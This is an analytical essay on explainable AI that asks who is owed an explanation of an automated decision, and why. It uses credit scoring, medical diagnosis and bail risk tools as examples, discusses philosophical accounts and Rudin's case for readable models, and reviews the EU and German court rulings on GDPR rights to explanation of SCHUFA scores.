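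To illustrate the "how" question, Zednik imagines that the model has learned categories that roughly match character traits. An applicant who once lost money in a Ponzi scheme might look unremarkable to a bank employee, while the model combines several details and in effect classes the person as foolhardy. An engineer who wants to stop this has to find the category and work out how it affects the score. The "where" question matters for specialised hardware. For example, investigators may need to recover data from the chips in some self-driving cars after a fatal crash. An applicant may also want to know in which country the lender stores their data, since laws differ between countries.

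Zednik argues that to learn why a system behaves as it does, many stakeholders need to "look out" at the world in which it learned and operates, rather than into the black box. To answer a "what" question, one describes the function f that takes the system from its inputs to its outputs. To answer a "why" question, one shows that f corresponds to some regularity f′ in the world, such as a relationship between people's incomes and whether they repay. His example is an old and probably apocryphal story about a neural network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. All the photographs of friendly tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those of enemy tanks on a cloudy one, so the network was distinguishing sunny days from cloudy ones. A heatmap, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected the output, would probably have picked out the clouds, and a viewer could then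 have seen that the network's success had nothing to do with tanks.

An example from Nyrup and Robinson supports him. A model predicts traffic jams at a junction whenever there is activity in one group of camera pixels. If those pixels show the turn-off that leads to the junction, an engineer can see why the rule works and predict that it may fail when roadworks divert the traffic. If they show a car park in another part of the city, the rule is just as simple, but the engineer has no idea why it works. The coma model has the same problem. Physicians can already see its formula, but they don't know enough about brains to see why it works.

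A better method of explanation could not fill that gap. Hullman points out in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that an explanation is computed from the model, so it can at most help someone extract information that the model's inputs and outputs already contain. Her argument concerns an ideally rational decision-maker, and real people can still benefit a great deal from a clearer presentation. But a lender that wants to know whether its model will work in a new country should test it there.

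Zednik seems right that "why" questions often have little to do with a network's internals. But looking to the world for an answer still requires evidence about the model, because we can't compare its behaviour with the world until we know which inputs it responds to. A regularity can also be real without being an acceptable reason for a decision. If people in a redlined neighbourhood did default more often, a model that used home addresses would be tracking a real regularity. That would answer the "why" question in Zednik's sense, but an applicant from the neighbourhood could still object to the lender using that regularity.

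### Matching purposes to audiences and questions

Langer and colleagues offer the most complete list of purposes. From more than 100 publications, they extracted 29 aims that explanations are supposed to serve and linked each to the stakeholders most likely to have it. Developers, for example, want to find bugs, and regulators want to know who is accountable. Most of the publications did not test whether explanations served these aims, so the list mainly records what researchers hope for. Where a publication did not name the stakeholders, Langer and colleagues mostly matched them to aims by common sense. The list also has no entry for contesting a decision, which is arguably what a refused applicant most needs to do. The nearest entry is fairness, but an applicant can have good reason to contest a fair model's decision if somebody entered the wrong income.

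To turn a purpose into an explanation, the lender needs to know what its audience will ask. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, compiled a "question bank" for this and used it in interviews with 20 people who designed AI products at IBM. Three of its nine categories cover general facts about the system: its *input* (the training data), its *output* and its *performance*. *How* covers the model's overall logic, *why* covers the reasons for a particular prediction, and *why not* covers the reasons it didn't make the prediction the person expected. *What if* covers what would happen if the facts were different. *How to be that* covers what would have to change to get another result, and *how to still be this* covers how much could change without affecting the result.

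The table combines the two lists and adds contesting. The choice of questions is a judgement, and an organisation should check it with the people concerned.

| Purpose | Main audience | What they must be able to work out | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Developers | What causes an error, and what would fix it | How, why, input, performance |
| Knowing when to rely on an output | Users, such as loan officers and doctors | Whether this is a case the model tends to get wrong | Performance, output, input, sometimes why |
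| Contesting a decision | Affected people and those who represent them | Whether the decision rested on a wrong fact or an unacceptable factor | Why, why not |
| Auditing | Examiners | Whether the model follows the rules and treats similar people alike | How, what if, input, performance |
| Consent | Patients and other affected people | What part the system will play, and how often it is wrong | Output, performance |
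| Scientific insight | Researchers who use the model | Whether a pattern in the model reflects something real | How, input |

Liao and colleagues also match the questions to explanation methods, so a lender can check a method before buying it. Feature attribution for a single decision addresses the "why" question, but a chart of attributions is the wrong thing to send an applicant who wants to know what would have changed the result, which is the "how to be that" question. Counterfactual methods can address that question, though Buchholz warns about using them as advice.

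Explaining why is also less important for some purposes than researchers tend to assume. Nyrup and Robinson describe a hospital tool that detects sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The clinicians who used it did not care what had caused a patient's sepsis, because the treatment was the same whatever the cause. They wanted to know what data the tool used, how its developers had validated it and which decisions it was meant to support.

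The question bank is biased toward questions that existing methods can answer, because its compilers started from those and then added others that came up in the interviews. For *What do algorithms explain?*, Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024) instead imagined a curious person whose email program has marked a message as spam, and wrote down seven things that person might ask. Some were about the filter, such as how it distinguishes spam from other messages, but another, what distinguishes spam from normal email, was about email itself. They conclude that current algorithms can answer only questions that reduce to how to represent the model as a simple function of attributes that people can interpret. "Why do you refuse people with my score?" does not reduce to that, since it is about the lender's policy. If the lender considers only the questions in the question bank, it could miss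 the one its applicants most want to ask.

*Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) proposes that designers start by collecting users' questions and let these determine the method, design and evaluation. In *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), the question, audience and context also guide how an analyst produces an explanation.

### Does any purpose count?

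All of these accounts help an organisation choose an audience once it has a purpose, but there is a possible purpose for explaining a system to almost anyone. If every purpose counts, calling an audience "suitable" doesn't distinguish it from any other.

Nyrup and Robinson discuss an extreme version of this objection. An AI system predicts that a patient will not wake from a coma, and the relatives ask why. Suppose they believe in astrology, and the only purpose of the explanation is to help them tell a coherent story about the illness, whether or not it is true. Then information about the position of the stars is a good explanation. Nyrup and Robinson accept this, but deny that it makes the idea of a good explanation empty. A height of 180 centimetres may be tall for a miner and short for a basketball player, but "tall" is still a useful word. In medicine people nearly always want accuracy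 as well as a coherent story, and astrology is not accurate. If someone proposed giving the relatives only a comforting story, the right objection would be that this is paternalistic and possibly manipulative. Nyrup and Robinson think it is better to have that ethical argument openly than to hide it in the definition of an explanation.

This defends the definition well, but it does less to narrow down the audience. If the purpose is to satisfy a neighbour's curiosity about why the lender refused the applicant a loan, the neighbour is the audience, and an accurate account of the applicant's debts would be an excellent explanation. Something outside the definition has to rule this out, such as the moral and legal scrutiny that Langer and colleagues recommend. Their example is a driver who wants a self-driving car to put the driver's survival first in an accident, which may be impossible to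 justify to everyone else on the road. A purpose therefore has to be justified as well as stated. The natural justification is that the person stands to lose something through the system or has to answer for what it does, and neither is true of the neighbour.

### Who chooses the purpose?

The second objection is more practical. Explanations cost money, and the organisation that pays for them usually decides what they are for. According to Langer and colleagues, deployers want people to accept their systems, and the worst outcome for them is a system that works properly but that nobody will use. A lender with that goal could follow Buchholz's account fully and still produce explanations that mainly reassure people. Explanatory pragmatism does little to prevent this, because the purposes that count are those of the people having the discussion, who may all be the lender's own staff. The interviews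 by Bhatt and colleagues fit this worry, since most of the explanations they heard about went to the organisations' own engineers.

Anybody can start a discussion, and the framework does not give the lender's purpose priority. A regulator or a consumer group can therefore judge the lender's letters by its own purpose, but doing so does not get the applicant a better letter.

A better reply is that acceptance does not depend on understanding. Renftle and colleagues criticise the common assumption that explaining a model will make people trust it. People may understand an explanation and remain unconvinced, and they may trust a system they know nothing about because of its track record or the reputation of those who promote it. If the lender only wants acceptance, an advertisement might work as well as an explanation. But knowing when to rely on a system does require understanding. A loan officer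 who has to tell good risk estimates from bad ones needs to know something about where the model goes wrong, and a good reputation cannot replace that knowledge. One can therefore test any proposed purpose by asking whether the audience has to understand anything to achieve it, and acceptance fails this test.

The lender could still choose a genuine but convenient purpose, such as debugging, and declare its engineers the audience. Starting from the full list of stakeholders and asking what each of them has to do prevents this, because it shows whom the lender has left out. Getting the lender to spend money on those people may still take a law or public pressure.

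### A test of suitability

These replies suggest a test. An audience is suitable for an explanation if it meets three conditions:

1. **A stake.** The system's results can harm or benefit these people, or they are responsible for the system or for checking it.
2. **A task that requires understanding.** They have something to do that they would do worse if they merely trusted the system or somebody's assurance about it.
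3. **The means to act.** They have the knowledge, time and authority to use what they learn, or someone who can use it for them.

The third condition is based on a distinction Langer and colleagues draw between knowing whether a system has a property and the system having it. An explanation can show an applicant that a decision was unfair, but the decision stays unfair until somebody changes it. For example, an applicant who discovers that the lender used the wrong income can't get the loan decision corrected if there is nobody to report the error to.

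The engineer who debugs the model meets all three conditions. A refused applicant meets them for the purpose of contesting the decision, if the lender has an appeals process. The curious neighbour fails the first condition. An earlier borrower whose data trained the model has a stake in how the lender uses that data, but no task that requires understanding why the lender refused a stranger. A loan officer who cannot override the model cannot act on an explanation of when to distrust it, but may need a different explanation to answer applicants' questions. Because the result depends on both the person and the purpose, the lender has to repeat the test for each new purpose.

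Someone can pass the test even when no good explanation exists for them. The physician deciding whether to bring the coma model to a new hospital has a stake, a task and the authority to decide, but an explanation of the model cannot give them what they need.

The lender can reasonably leave out someone who has no stake, or no task that requires understanding. If someone only lacks the means to act, the lender should first try to provide those means. Otherwise it could exclude every applicant from the audience by abolishing appeals. Nyrup and Robinson describe a hospital that trained two nurses to monitor a sepsis model continuously and translate its outputs into actions for the specialists treating each patient. Zednik suggests a similar solution for systems that only experts can explain, in which an expert witness protects the rights of someone who could never follow the details. The expert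 becomes an audience on that person's behalf and needs an explanation detailed enough to find a mistake.

Several audiences will usually pass the test, and it does not rank them. For example, someone refused a store card and someone refused a mortgage may have the same task and the same right of appeal, though the mortgage applicant has far more to lose.

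## How the consequences of a decision change who is owed an explanation

A lender seems to owe a better explanation to someone refused a mortgage, who may lose the house they hoped to buy, than to someone refused a store card, who may have to wait a few months for a new sofa. Most researchers agree that the consequences of a decision matter. They agree less on whose losses count, and on whether high stakes call for an explanation or for something else, such as better testing.

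### When nobody needs an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, write that explanation is unnecessary when unacceptable results have no significant consequences, or when people have studied the problem so well, and validated the system so thoroughly in real use, that they trust its decisions even though it is imperfect. Their examples are ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. Errors in collision avoidance can be harmful, so that system must qualify through its track record. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), an introduction to the field, adds film recommendations to these examples.

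The low-stakes exemption does not specify for whom the consequences must be insignificant. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, objects that the need for an explanation depends on who would receive it. An engineer may need one to debug a sorting machine or find a security hole in it, and people who see targeted advertisements may want to know how companies profile them. Lending raises the same problem, since one wrongly refused mortgage makes no difference to a bank with a hundred thousand customers. If the bank judged significance by its own losses, it could exempt itself from explaining almost any refusal. The exemption is defensible only if errors are insignificant for everyone they affect.

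The track-record exemption has a different weakness, which follows from Doshi-Velez and Kim's own account of why people need explanations. They trace the need to *incompleteness*, meaning that designers cannot fully specify what they want from the system. This differs from uncertainty, which can be measured, as when engineers calculate how unsure they are of a missile's position. A lender that wants a fair credit model cannot list every way it might be unfair, so the lender cannot test for all of them, and somebody has to look at the model's reasons to notice the ones the lender missed. A credit model therefore does not qualify for the exemption just because it predicts defaults well.

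A lender's track record is also incomplete. The lender finds out whether the people it approved repaid their loans, but it usually never learns whether the people it refused would have. It therefore has the least evidence about wrongful refusals, the errors that matter most to applicants.

### Why affected people have a claim

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) makes a detailed moral, rather than legal, case for explaining decisions to the people they affect. One of its examples is a model that Washington, D.C. used from 2009 to evaluate its schoolteachers. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain.

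Vredenburgh bases the right to an explanation on people's interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, which is the ability to influence the rules that govern them, plan their lives to meet those rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. This interest is weighty only in institutions that have power over people and that people cannot realistically avoid, including private institutions that distribute goods people can hardly do without. Credit is often such a good, unlike film recommendations.

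Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations as well as evidence of wrongdoing, and gives the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs and was turned down for all of them after personality tests. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most people in Behm's position have no lawyer in the family and would not have recognised the score as a sign of discrimination. They need to know why the employer considers the test relevant to the job before they can see that something is wrong.

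She thinks institutions owe people a high-level description of the rules and the reasons for them, along with free expert help in using it. She does not ask institutions to describe everything a model did in each person's case, which she thinks would cost too much. The Australian government, for example, used an algorithm to find welfare recipients who had supposedly been overpaid. It spread each person's annual income evenly over the year, which produced false debts for people with seasonal work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct the mistakes without an individual explanation.

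A right to an explanation of the rule behind a decision helps when the rule is at fault. It does not help a loan applicant whose income a clerk mistyped, because the lender's rules may be sound. That applicant needs to see the figures the lender used, so the right should cover those too.

Fleisher argues that if institutions owe people a justification for how an AI system treats them, then making the system less opaque may be a moral obligation. A lender, for example, cannot give an applicant the real reasons for a refusal unless somebody at the lender knows them. When the stakes are high for applicants, then, some of the lender's own staff need an explanation too.

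For Vredenburgh, the right to an explanation also depends on the stakes, and it does not apply when they are low. When the stakes are high and an institution distributes harms or entitlements, it may not use an opaque procedure that leaves people unable to learn how to meet the rules. When the stakes are high but the institution distributes benefits, such as jobs, more abstract explanations are enough, and an AI system could replace some human experts.

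In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) deny that people have such a right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. According to MINT, a research group they are affiliated with, they consider a general right often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted. Vredenburgh's limits answer part of this criticism, since the right she defends is far from general. But Karlan and Kugelberg also criticize rights to higher-level explanations, so they disagree with her about more than how much detail people should get.

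### The person who takes the decision

People other than those affected by a decision can also have a moral claim to an explanation. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a human resources manager, Herbert, who rejects a Black applicant, April, because of her race and gender. Herbert is to blame. If a fully automated system ranks April last for the same reasons, there may be nobody to blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

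Baum and colleagues argue that companies should often close the gap by having a person make the decision with the system's advice. Someone who expects blame for a bad decision has a reason to be careful. Blaming the system's developer instead is not always an option, because the developer may have been unable to foresee the discrimination. And if only the developer were responsible, companies could use the system carelessly.

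But people are responsible only for what they are in a position to know. If Herbert sees only the ranking, he may be responsible for rejecting April but not for discriminating against her. He therefore needs the reasons behind the ranking, especially if he disagrees with it. A recommendation can be the best one given the system's information but terrible once that information is combined with something else Herbert knows, and he cannot combine them without knowing what the system relied on. Similarly, a loan officer who hears that an applicant starts a better-paid job next month cannot tell how much this should change the decision without knowing how much the current salary affected the score.

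It seems right to blame Herbert anyway for relying on a ranking he could not question, but he still has to either obtain the reasons or stop using the system.

This argument applies only to people who actually make the decision. If loan officers are not allowed to override the score, senior staff, rather than the officers, need to understand what it means.

### Reliability instead of explanation

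Some philosophers think high stakes are a reason to care less about explanation and more about testing. *Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022) discusses the ethicist Alex John London's argument for this view in medicine. London points out that doctors' knowledge of causes is often fragmentary, so opaque AI is not radically different from ordinary medical decisions. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy because of a theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. London argues that patients suffer if demands for explanation take priority over careful testing.

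Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, doubts that there is an important black box problem. She argues that words like "interpretable" have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so they are of little help in solving the problems that led people to demand interpretability. A lender worried about discrimination, for instance, could compare how its model treats similar applicants from different groups without knowing how the model works.

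The argument from reliability is strongest when everyone wants the same thing from the system. A patient and a hospital both want the correct diagnosis, so the patient has good reason to prefer an opaque system if it is more accurate. A lender and an applicant want different things, because the lender can accept some wrong refusals as a cost of doing business, while the people it wrongly refuses cannot.

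Even in medicine, the argument seems to have limits. In a 2025 review of the medical debate, Blackman finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI tool that lacks an explanation. That fits the argument about Herbert, because a doctor who treats a tool's output as advice can still give their own reasons.

### Do critics hold AI to a stricter standard than people?

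In 2018 a committee of the UK House of Lords said that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) reply in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that human decision-makers do not meet this standard either. They quote a researcher who says human credit checkers rely heavily on the first few seconds and on how much they like the applicant, so a well-dressed young person has a better chance than an unshaven one. People are often wrong about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards without realising it.

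We normally accept explanations that refer to beliefs and goals. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, nobody asks about the state of her neurons. Zerilli and colleagues want AI decisions to be explained in a similar way. They fear that asking for more will keep accurate systems out of the areas that could benefit most. They support a right to explanation and object only to how deep some explanations are expected to go.

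Psychological research gives some support to the charge of a double standard. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suspect that people worry less about human decisions because they wrongly believe they understand them (reported in Young, 2022).

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that people are opaque but still defends a higher standard for AI. Hill argues that human minds work in fairly uniform ways and that we have long experience of how they go wrong. AI systems learn from very different data, serve different goals and change quickly, so they may discriminate in new ways, and that discrimination may be hidden in new ways. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms, but only for certain kinds of situation.

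Hill's reply is convincing, but it mostly concerns developers and auditors, who have to look for unfamiliar faults and may need much more detail about a model than anyone would request about a loan officer. A rejected applicant has the same task whether a person or a model made the decision, and needs roughly the same reasons. Zerilli and colleagues can therefore be right about applicants even if Hill is right about auditors.

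### Rudin's case for readable models

In a later paper, *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli argues that everyday reasons are often enough to judge whether a decision was justified, even when the stakes are high, as long as they let people track the system's behaviour. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example that counts against this. Most models that predict whether a defendant will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a post-hoc method could explain a prediction as "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black". That explanation might match the model's predictions well but misdescribe how the model made them.

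Rudin concludes that organisations should not use black-box models with post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions when they could use models that people can understand. If a post-hoc explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in 10% of cases, and a defendant cannot tell whether their case is one of them.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half the forms contain at least one mistake, and she reports that such mistakes have sometimes determined bail decisions. The score also ignores the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to account for it themselves, and many may not know that they need to.

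She compares COMPAS with a model that a learning algorithm produced from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years if any of these rules applies:

- the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20;
- the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences;
- the defendant has more than three prior offences.

Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On the Florida data its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS.

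Anyone in the courtroom can understand this model and see what is objectionable about it. It predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, including those with no criminal record, and a defence lawyer could challenge that immediately. A readable model can still be unfair, but it lets people argue about whether its rule is acceptable instead of about what the rule is.

Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box if an equally accurate readable model exists. Her weaker alternative would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are at the same task. This partly answers London, because a hospital or court that can have both accuracy and readability does not need to choose between them. In a project on New York's electricity grid, she found that the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most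 1%, while being able to interpret the results helped the team correct its data and improve its predictions considerably.

She admits that readable models take more expertise and computing time to build, and that they are harder to define for images. Her argument is therefore strong for loans and bail, where the data consist of meaningful facts such as income or prior offences, and weaker for medical scans. Even a loan model that the lender's engineers can read may still need to be explained to applicants.

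### Explaining why doctors should rely on a system

Theunissen and Browning stand between those who want post-hoc explanations and those who are satisfied with accuracy. They describe a Google system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, that was about 90% accurate on sharp, well-lit and centred images. In real clinics many images were blurred or badly lit, and the system often could not read them, which made it a burden to the nurses who had to use it. Although the accuracy score was correct, the nurses could not judge from it whether the system would work for them.

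According to Theunissen and Browning, medical staff need an *institutional explanation*, an account of why the system is fit for its task in the place where they work. It covers what the designers wanted the system to do, whose data they used, how they involved medical staff, how they measured accuracy and who will check the system over time. It also covers value judgements, because these affect how doctors should use the results to avoid overtreating patients. A doctor using a system to detect skin cancer, for example, should know that its developers trained it mainly on images of light skin and that it is probably less reliable on darker skin.

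A neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Hospitals had been giving these patients more intensive care, which lowered their death rate. A feature attribution could show that asthma reduced the predicted risk, but a doctor might conclude that such patients need less care. The doctor can avoid this mistake by knowing that the network learned from patients who had received the usual treatment.

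This seems the best account of what users need in order to rely on a system, and it strengthens London's demand for testing by specifying what the tests have to show. However, it depends on trust in the institution. Theunissen and Browning compare it to a surgical consent form, which reassures patients only because they already trust the training, certification and oversight behind it. Without similar oversight of AI companies, a developer's account of its own diligence is close to advertising, so an examiner has to check it. An institutional explanation also concerns the system as a whole, so a patient cannot learn from it whether the system misread their scan.

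### Five decisions compared

Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, argues for adjusting explanations to the risks and consequences of each use. But "high stakes" can mean several things, and they do not all affect the audience in the same way. The table separates four of these meanings, and its entries are judgements about typical cases.

| Decision | Severity of an error | Reversibility | People affected | Chance to contest | Who must understand |
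|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film recommendation | A dull evening | Choose another film | Possibly millions of viewers | Viewers can ignore it | Developers |
| Route planner | Usually a delay | The driver can turn round | Many drivers, and people living on the route | Drivers can ignore it, residents cannot | Developers, and drivers a little |
| Loan | From inconvenience to losing a home | The lender can reconsider, sometimes too late | All the lender's applicants | Depends on the appeals process | Applicants, loan officers, managers, developers, examiners |
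| Diagnosis | Up to death | Often impossible after a delay or an operation | Every patient the system assesses | A second opinion, if there is time | Doctors, patients, hospital managers, developers, examiners |
| Bail | Jail for the defendant, or harm to others after a release | Nobody can give back time spent in jail | All defendants, and the public | A hearing and an appeal | Judges, defendants, lawyers, developers, examiners, the public |

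When the consequences of a decision are more severe, the people already owed an explanation mostly need a deeper one, because they have more to lose by misunderstanding. If an error would be irreversible, they need the explanation before anyone acts on the decision. When a decision affects many people, examiners also need an explanation, because they can see patterns that no individual could. If the people affected cannot contest a decision themselves, someone who can contest it for them needs an explanation too.

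Developers of a film recommendation system need to understand it well enough to fix it, while viewers only need to be able to choose something else. But if one service decides what millions of people watch, film-makers' incomes may depend on it. A regulator might then need to know what kinds of film it favours, even though each bad recommendation is still trivial.

A driver who uses a route planner should know what it ignores. A lorry driver, for example, has to know whether it takes bridge heights into account. An ambulance crew needs to know this too, and also how current the traffic data are, because the stakes are higher. If the planner sends thousands of cars down a quiet street, the residents suffer but cannot overrule it, so the local road authority needs to understand how the planner chooses between streets.

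Someone refused a store card should learn the main reasons and the figures the lender used. A mortgage applicant belongs to the same audience but needs more, including the lender's policy on risk, the reasons for it and a person who can answer questions, all before the seller finds another buyer. Vredenburgh adds that the importance of credit varies between societies. Correcting mistakes matters more where poorer people need loans to get an education. Where banks have to use several scoring models, a detailed account of one is less important.

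A doctor who uses an AI system for diagnosis needs an institutional explanation before using it, and reasons specific to the patient when its advice conflicts with the doctor's own judgement. Ploug and Holm expect in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (2025) that many patients will simply accept the diagnosis, while others will ask how good the AI is, what information about them it used, why the doctor followed its advice and why the diagnosis is not some other disease. Current explanation methods answer few of these questions, because they mostly show which inputs affect a model's output in general. The doctor has to answer the rest, and patients need a fuller explanation if the proposed treatment is an operation than if it is a cream. A hospital that let the system diagnose patients without a doctor would need somebody else to answer these questions.

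When a court uses a risk score to decide bail, the judge must know what the score includes and leaves out, and how often it is wrong. The defendant must be able to check the facts that went into it and understand the rule that the court applied. Tomsett and colleagues bring in the defendant's lawyers only at an appeal, but by then the defendant may have spent weeks in jail, so the lawyers need the rule, the inputs and the error rates at the first hearing. The public is also owed an explanation, because the court acts in its name and a wrong release can endanger other people. Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that people must be able to know about and challenge the power that governs them. The public needs to know the rule and how well it works, but does not need to see anyone's file. A newspaper could print the three rules from Florida in full,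 but not the formula behind COMPAS, which is a trade secret.

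## Who has a legal right to an explanation, and of what

An applicant who deserves an explanation may not have a legal right to one. That depends mostly on where they live and how the lender used its model. If the lender operates in the European Union, three laws matter: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 and the AI Act of 2024. These laws apply under different conditions, so an applicant may have a right under one but not another.

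### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A lender, for example, may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the applicant explicitly consents, or if a law authorises them. When it relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the applicant ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

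Article 15(1)(h) also gives the applicant a right to receive, on request, "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the decision's significance and likely consequences. Article 12 requires the lender to provide this information concisely and in plain language.

Scholars long disagreed about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of decisions made about them. It mentions "an explanation of the decision reached" only in Recital 71, and recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) reports that France and Hungary wrote an explicit right into their national laws. It argues that the right must exist in some form, because people cannot contest a decision they do not understand.

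The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of this in February 2025, in a case about a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian operator turned a customer down because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by giving the customer neither meaningful information nor proper reasons for withholding it. The court responsible for enforcing this decision did not know what the company had to disclose, so it asked the Court of Justice.

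The Court ruled that the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" in such a way that the customer can understand which of their personal data it used, and how. Sending the customer the algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is not a concise and intelligible explanation. The Court suggested that it might be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. (Whether counterfactuals help people to contest a decision is a separate question.)

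These requirements resemble Fleisher's demand for reasons that are both real and understandable. A lender that uses LIME to explain a neural network could fail to describe the procedure "actually applied". If LIME's simple formula gives a different result from the network in an applicant's case, the lender has described a procedure that it did not apply.

Article 22 covers only decisions with a significant effect. The customer won in the Austrian courts even though losing a €10 phone contract is a much smaller setback than losing a mortgage, so a lender should not assume that its store-card applicants fall below the threshold.

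Companies often refuse to explain a score by arguing that this would reveal a trade secret. Under the judgment, a company that wants to withhold information for this reason, or because it contains other people's data, must give the disputed material to the competent authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. A member state cannot have a rule that generally denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake. Even if the customer never sees the material, the authority or court must understand it well enough to judge what the customer would be missing. A lender that plans to rely on secrecy therefore has to prepare an explanation for the authority or court as well.

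### The SCHUFA judgments

Many lenders buy their scores from another company. The largest supplier in Germany is SCHUFA, a private credit bureau that holds data on more than 68 million people, according to *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* (Huertas). SCHUFA estimates how likely a person is to pay by comparing them with groups of people who had similar data in the past. The data include past payment defaults, recent credit activity, the length of the credit history and sometimes the person's address, according to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026).

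When a lender buys its scores, no single company can explain the whole decision. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("transparency only once it hurts"), recalls that banks used to refer refused customers to SCHUFA, which replied that it only supplied a probability and that the bank had made the decision. The Court of Justice ended this in December 2023. As the German consumer federation vzbv (2026) summarises the ruling, a score that is decisive in whether someone gets a contract counts as an automated decision under Article 22. But customers still had to prove that the score had been decisive, and only the bank knew how much weight it had given the score.

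On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, decided four cases on this point (I ZR 227/25 to 230/25). *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes one of them, which a man brought after receiving a letter from SCHUFA in October 2023. The letter contained a table of every score that SCHUFA had passed on about him in the previous twelve months, with a rating for each type of data. When the same bank had made several enquiries, the estimated probability that he would meet his obligations varied between 2.13% and 22.43%, and the letter did not explain why. The Higher Regional Court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to disclose how it weighted the most influential criteria and to explain how informative the score was.

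SCHUFA appealed and won all four cases, but the reasons gave refused customers much of what they had asked for. If a score led to an adverse decision, SCHUFA has to explain:

- the criteria by which it rates each type of data, because a list of ratings from "++" to "–" is not enough;
- how it weighs the types of data against each other;
- anything that is obviously puzzling, such as scores that differ widely.

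It does not have to supply a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation. The court also rejected SCHUFA's general claim that such an explanation would reveal a trade secret. It held, following the Court of Justice, that even a real trade secret has to be balanced against the customer's interest.

SCHUFA won on the question of when these duties apply. The Dresden judges had thought it irrelevant whether the score had harmed the man, but the Federal Court of Justice held that a score significantly affects someone only if another company relies on it decisively when it makes, carries out or ends a contract. However, the court made this much easier to prove. Customers need to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company, or an affiliated one, made an adverse decision at around the same time. Judges will then presume that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA can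 cast doubt on that. Six higher regional courts had demanded more from customers.

The Dresden court now has to check which scores had such an effect. It must also find out whether SCHUFA ever passed on the man's "base score", a general percentage that SCHUFA says it calculates only for the person's own information. If SCHUFA never did, he has no right to an explanation of it. The claimants may rewrite two requests that the Federal Court of Justice found too vague, one about the criteria that influence the score "most strongly" and one about how informative the score is. Pfitzer adds that, in the court's view, the GDPR gives people no right to information about a scoring model's scientific soundness. A refused customer can therefore learn how SCHUFA weighed their data but not whether that weighting predicts anything, which somebody else has to check.

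Hubrig objects that the court has reduced the right to information to a means of limiting damage after the event. She thinks citizens should be able to question a scoring system before it excludes them. The GDPR lets anyone see the data a company holds about them and have mistakes corrected, even if they haven't been refused anything. But someone about to look for a flat also needs to know which entries affect their score, and under these judgments they may have to be refused a flat before they can find out.

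A lower court had already ordered a much more specific explanation than the Federal Court of Justice, which did not prescribe a format. In April 2025 LG Bayreuth (2025), a judgment by a Bavarian regional court, required a company to state, for each item of data, what the customer's score would have been without it. If several similar items made no difference individually, the company had to report the score with all of them removed. Suppose a model checks only whether someone has ever missed a payment, and a customer has missed two. Removing either one leaves the score unchanged, so testing them separately would suggest that neither had any influence. The Bayreuth order avoids this mistake for similar items, but dissimilar ones, such as a missed payment and a recent change of address, could mask each other's influence in the same way.

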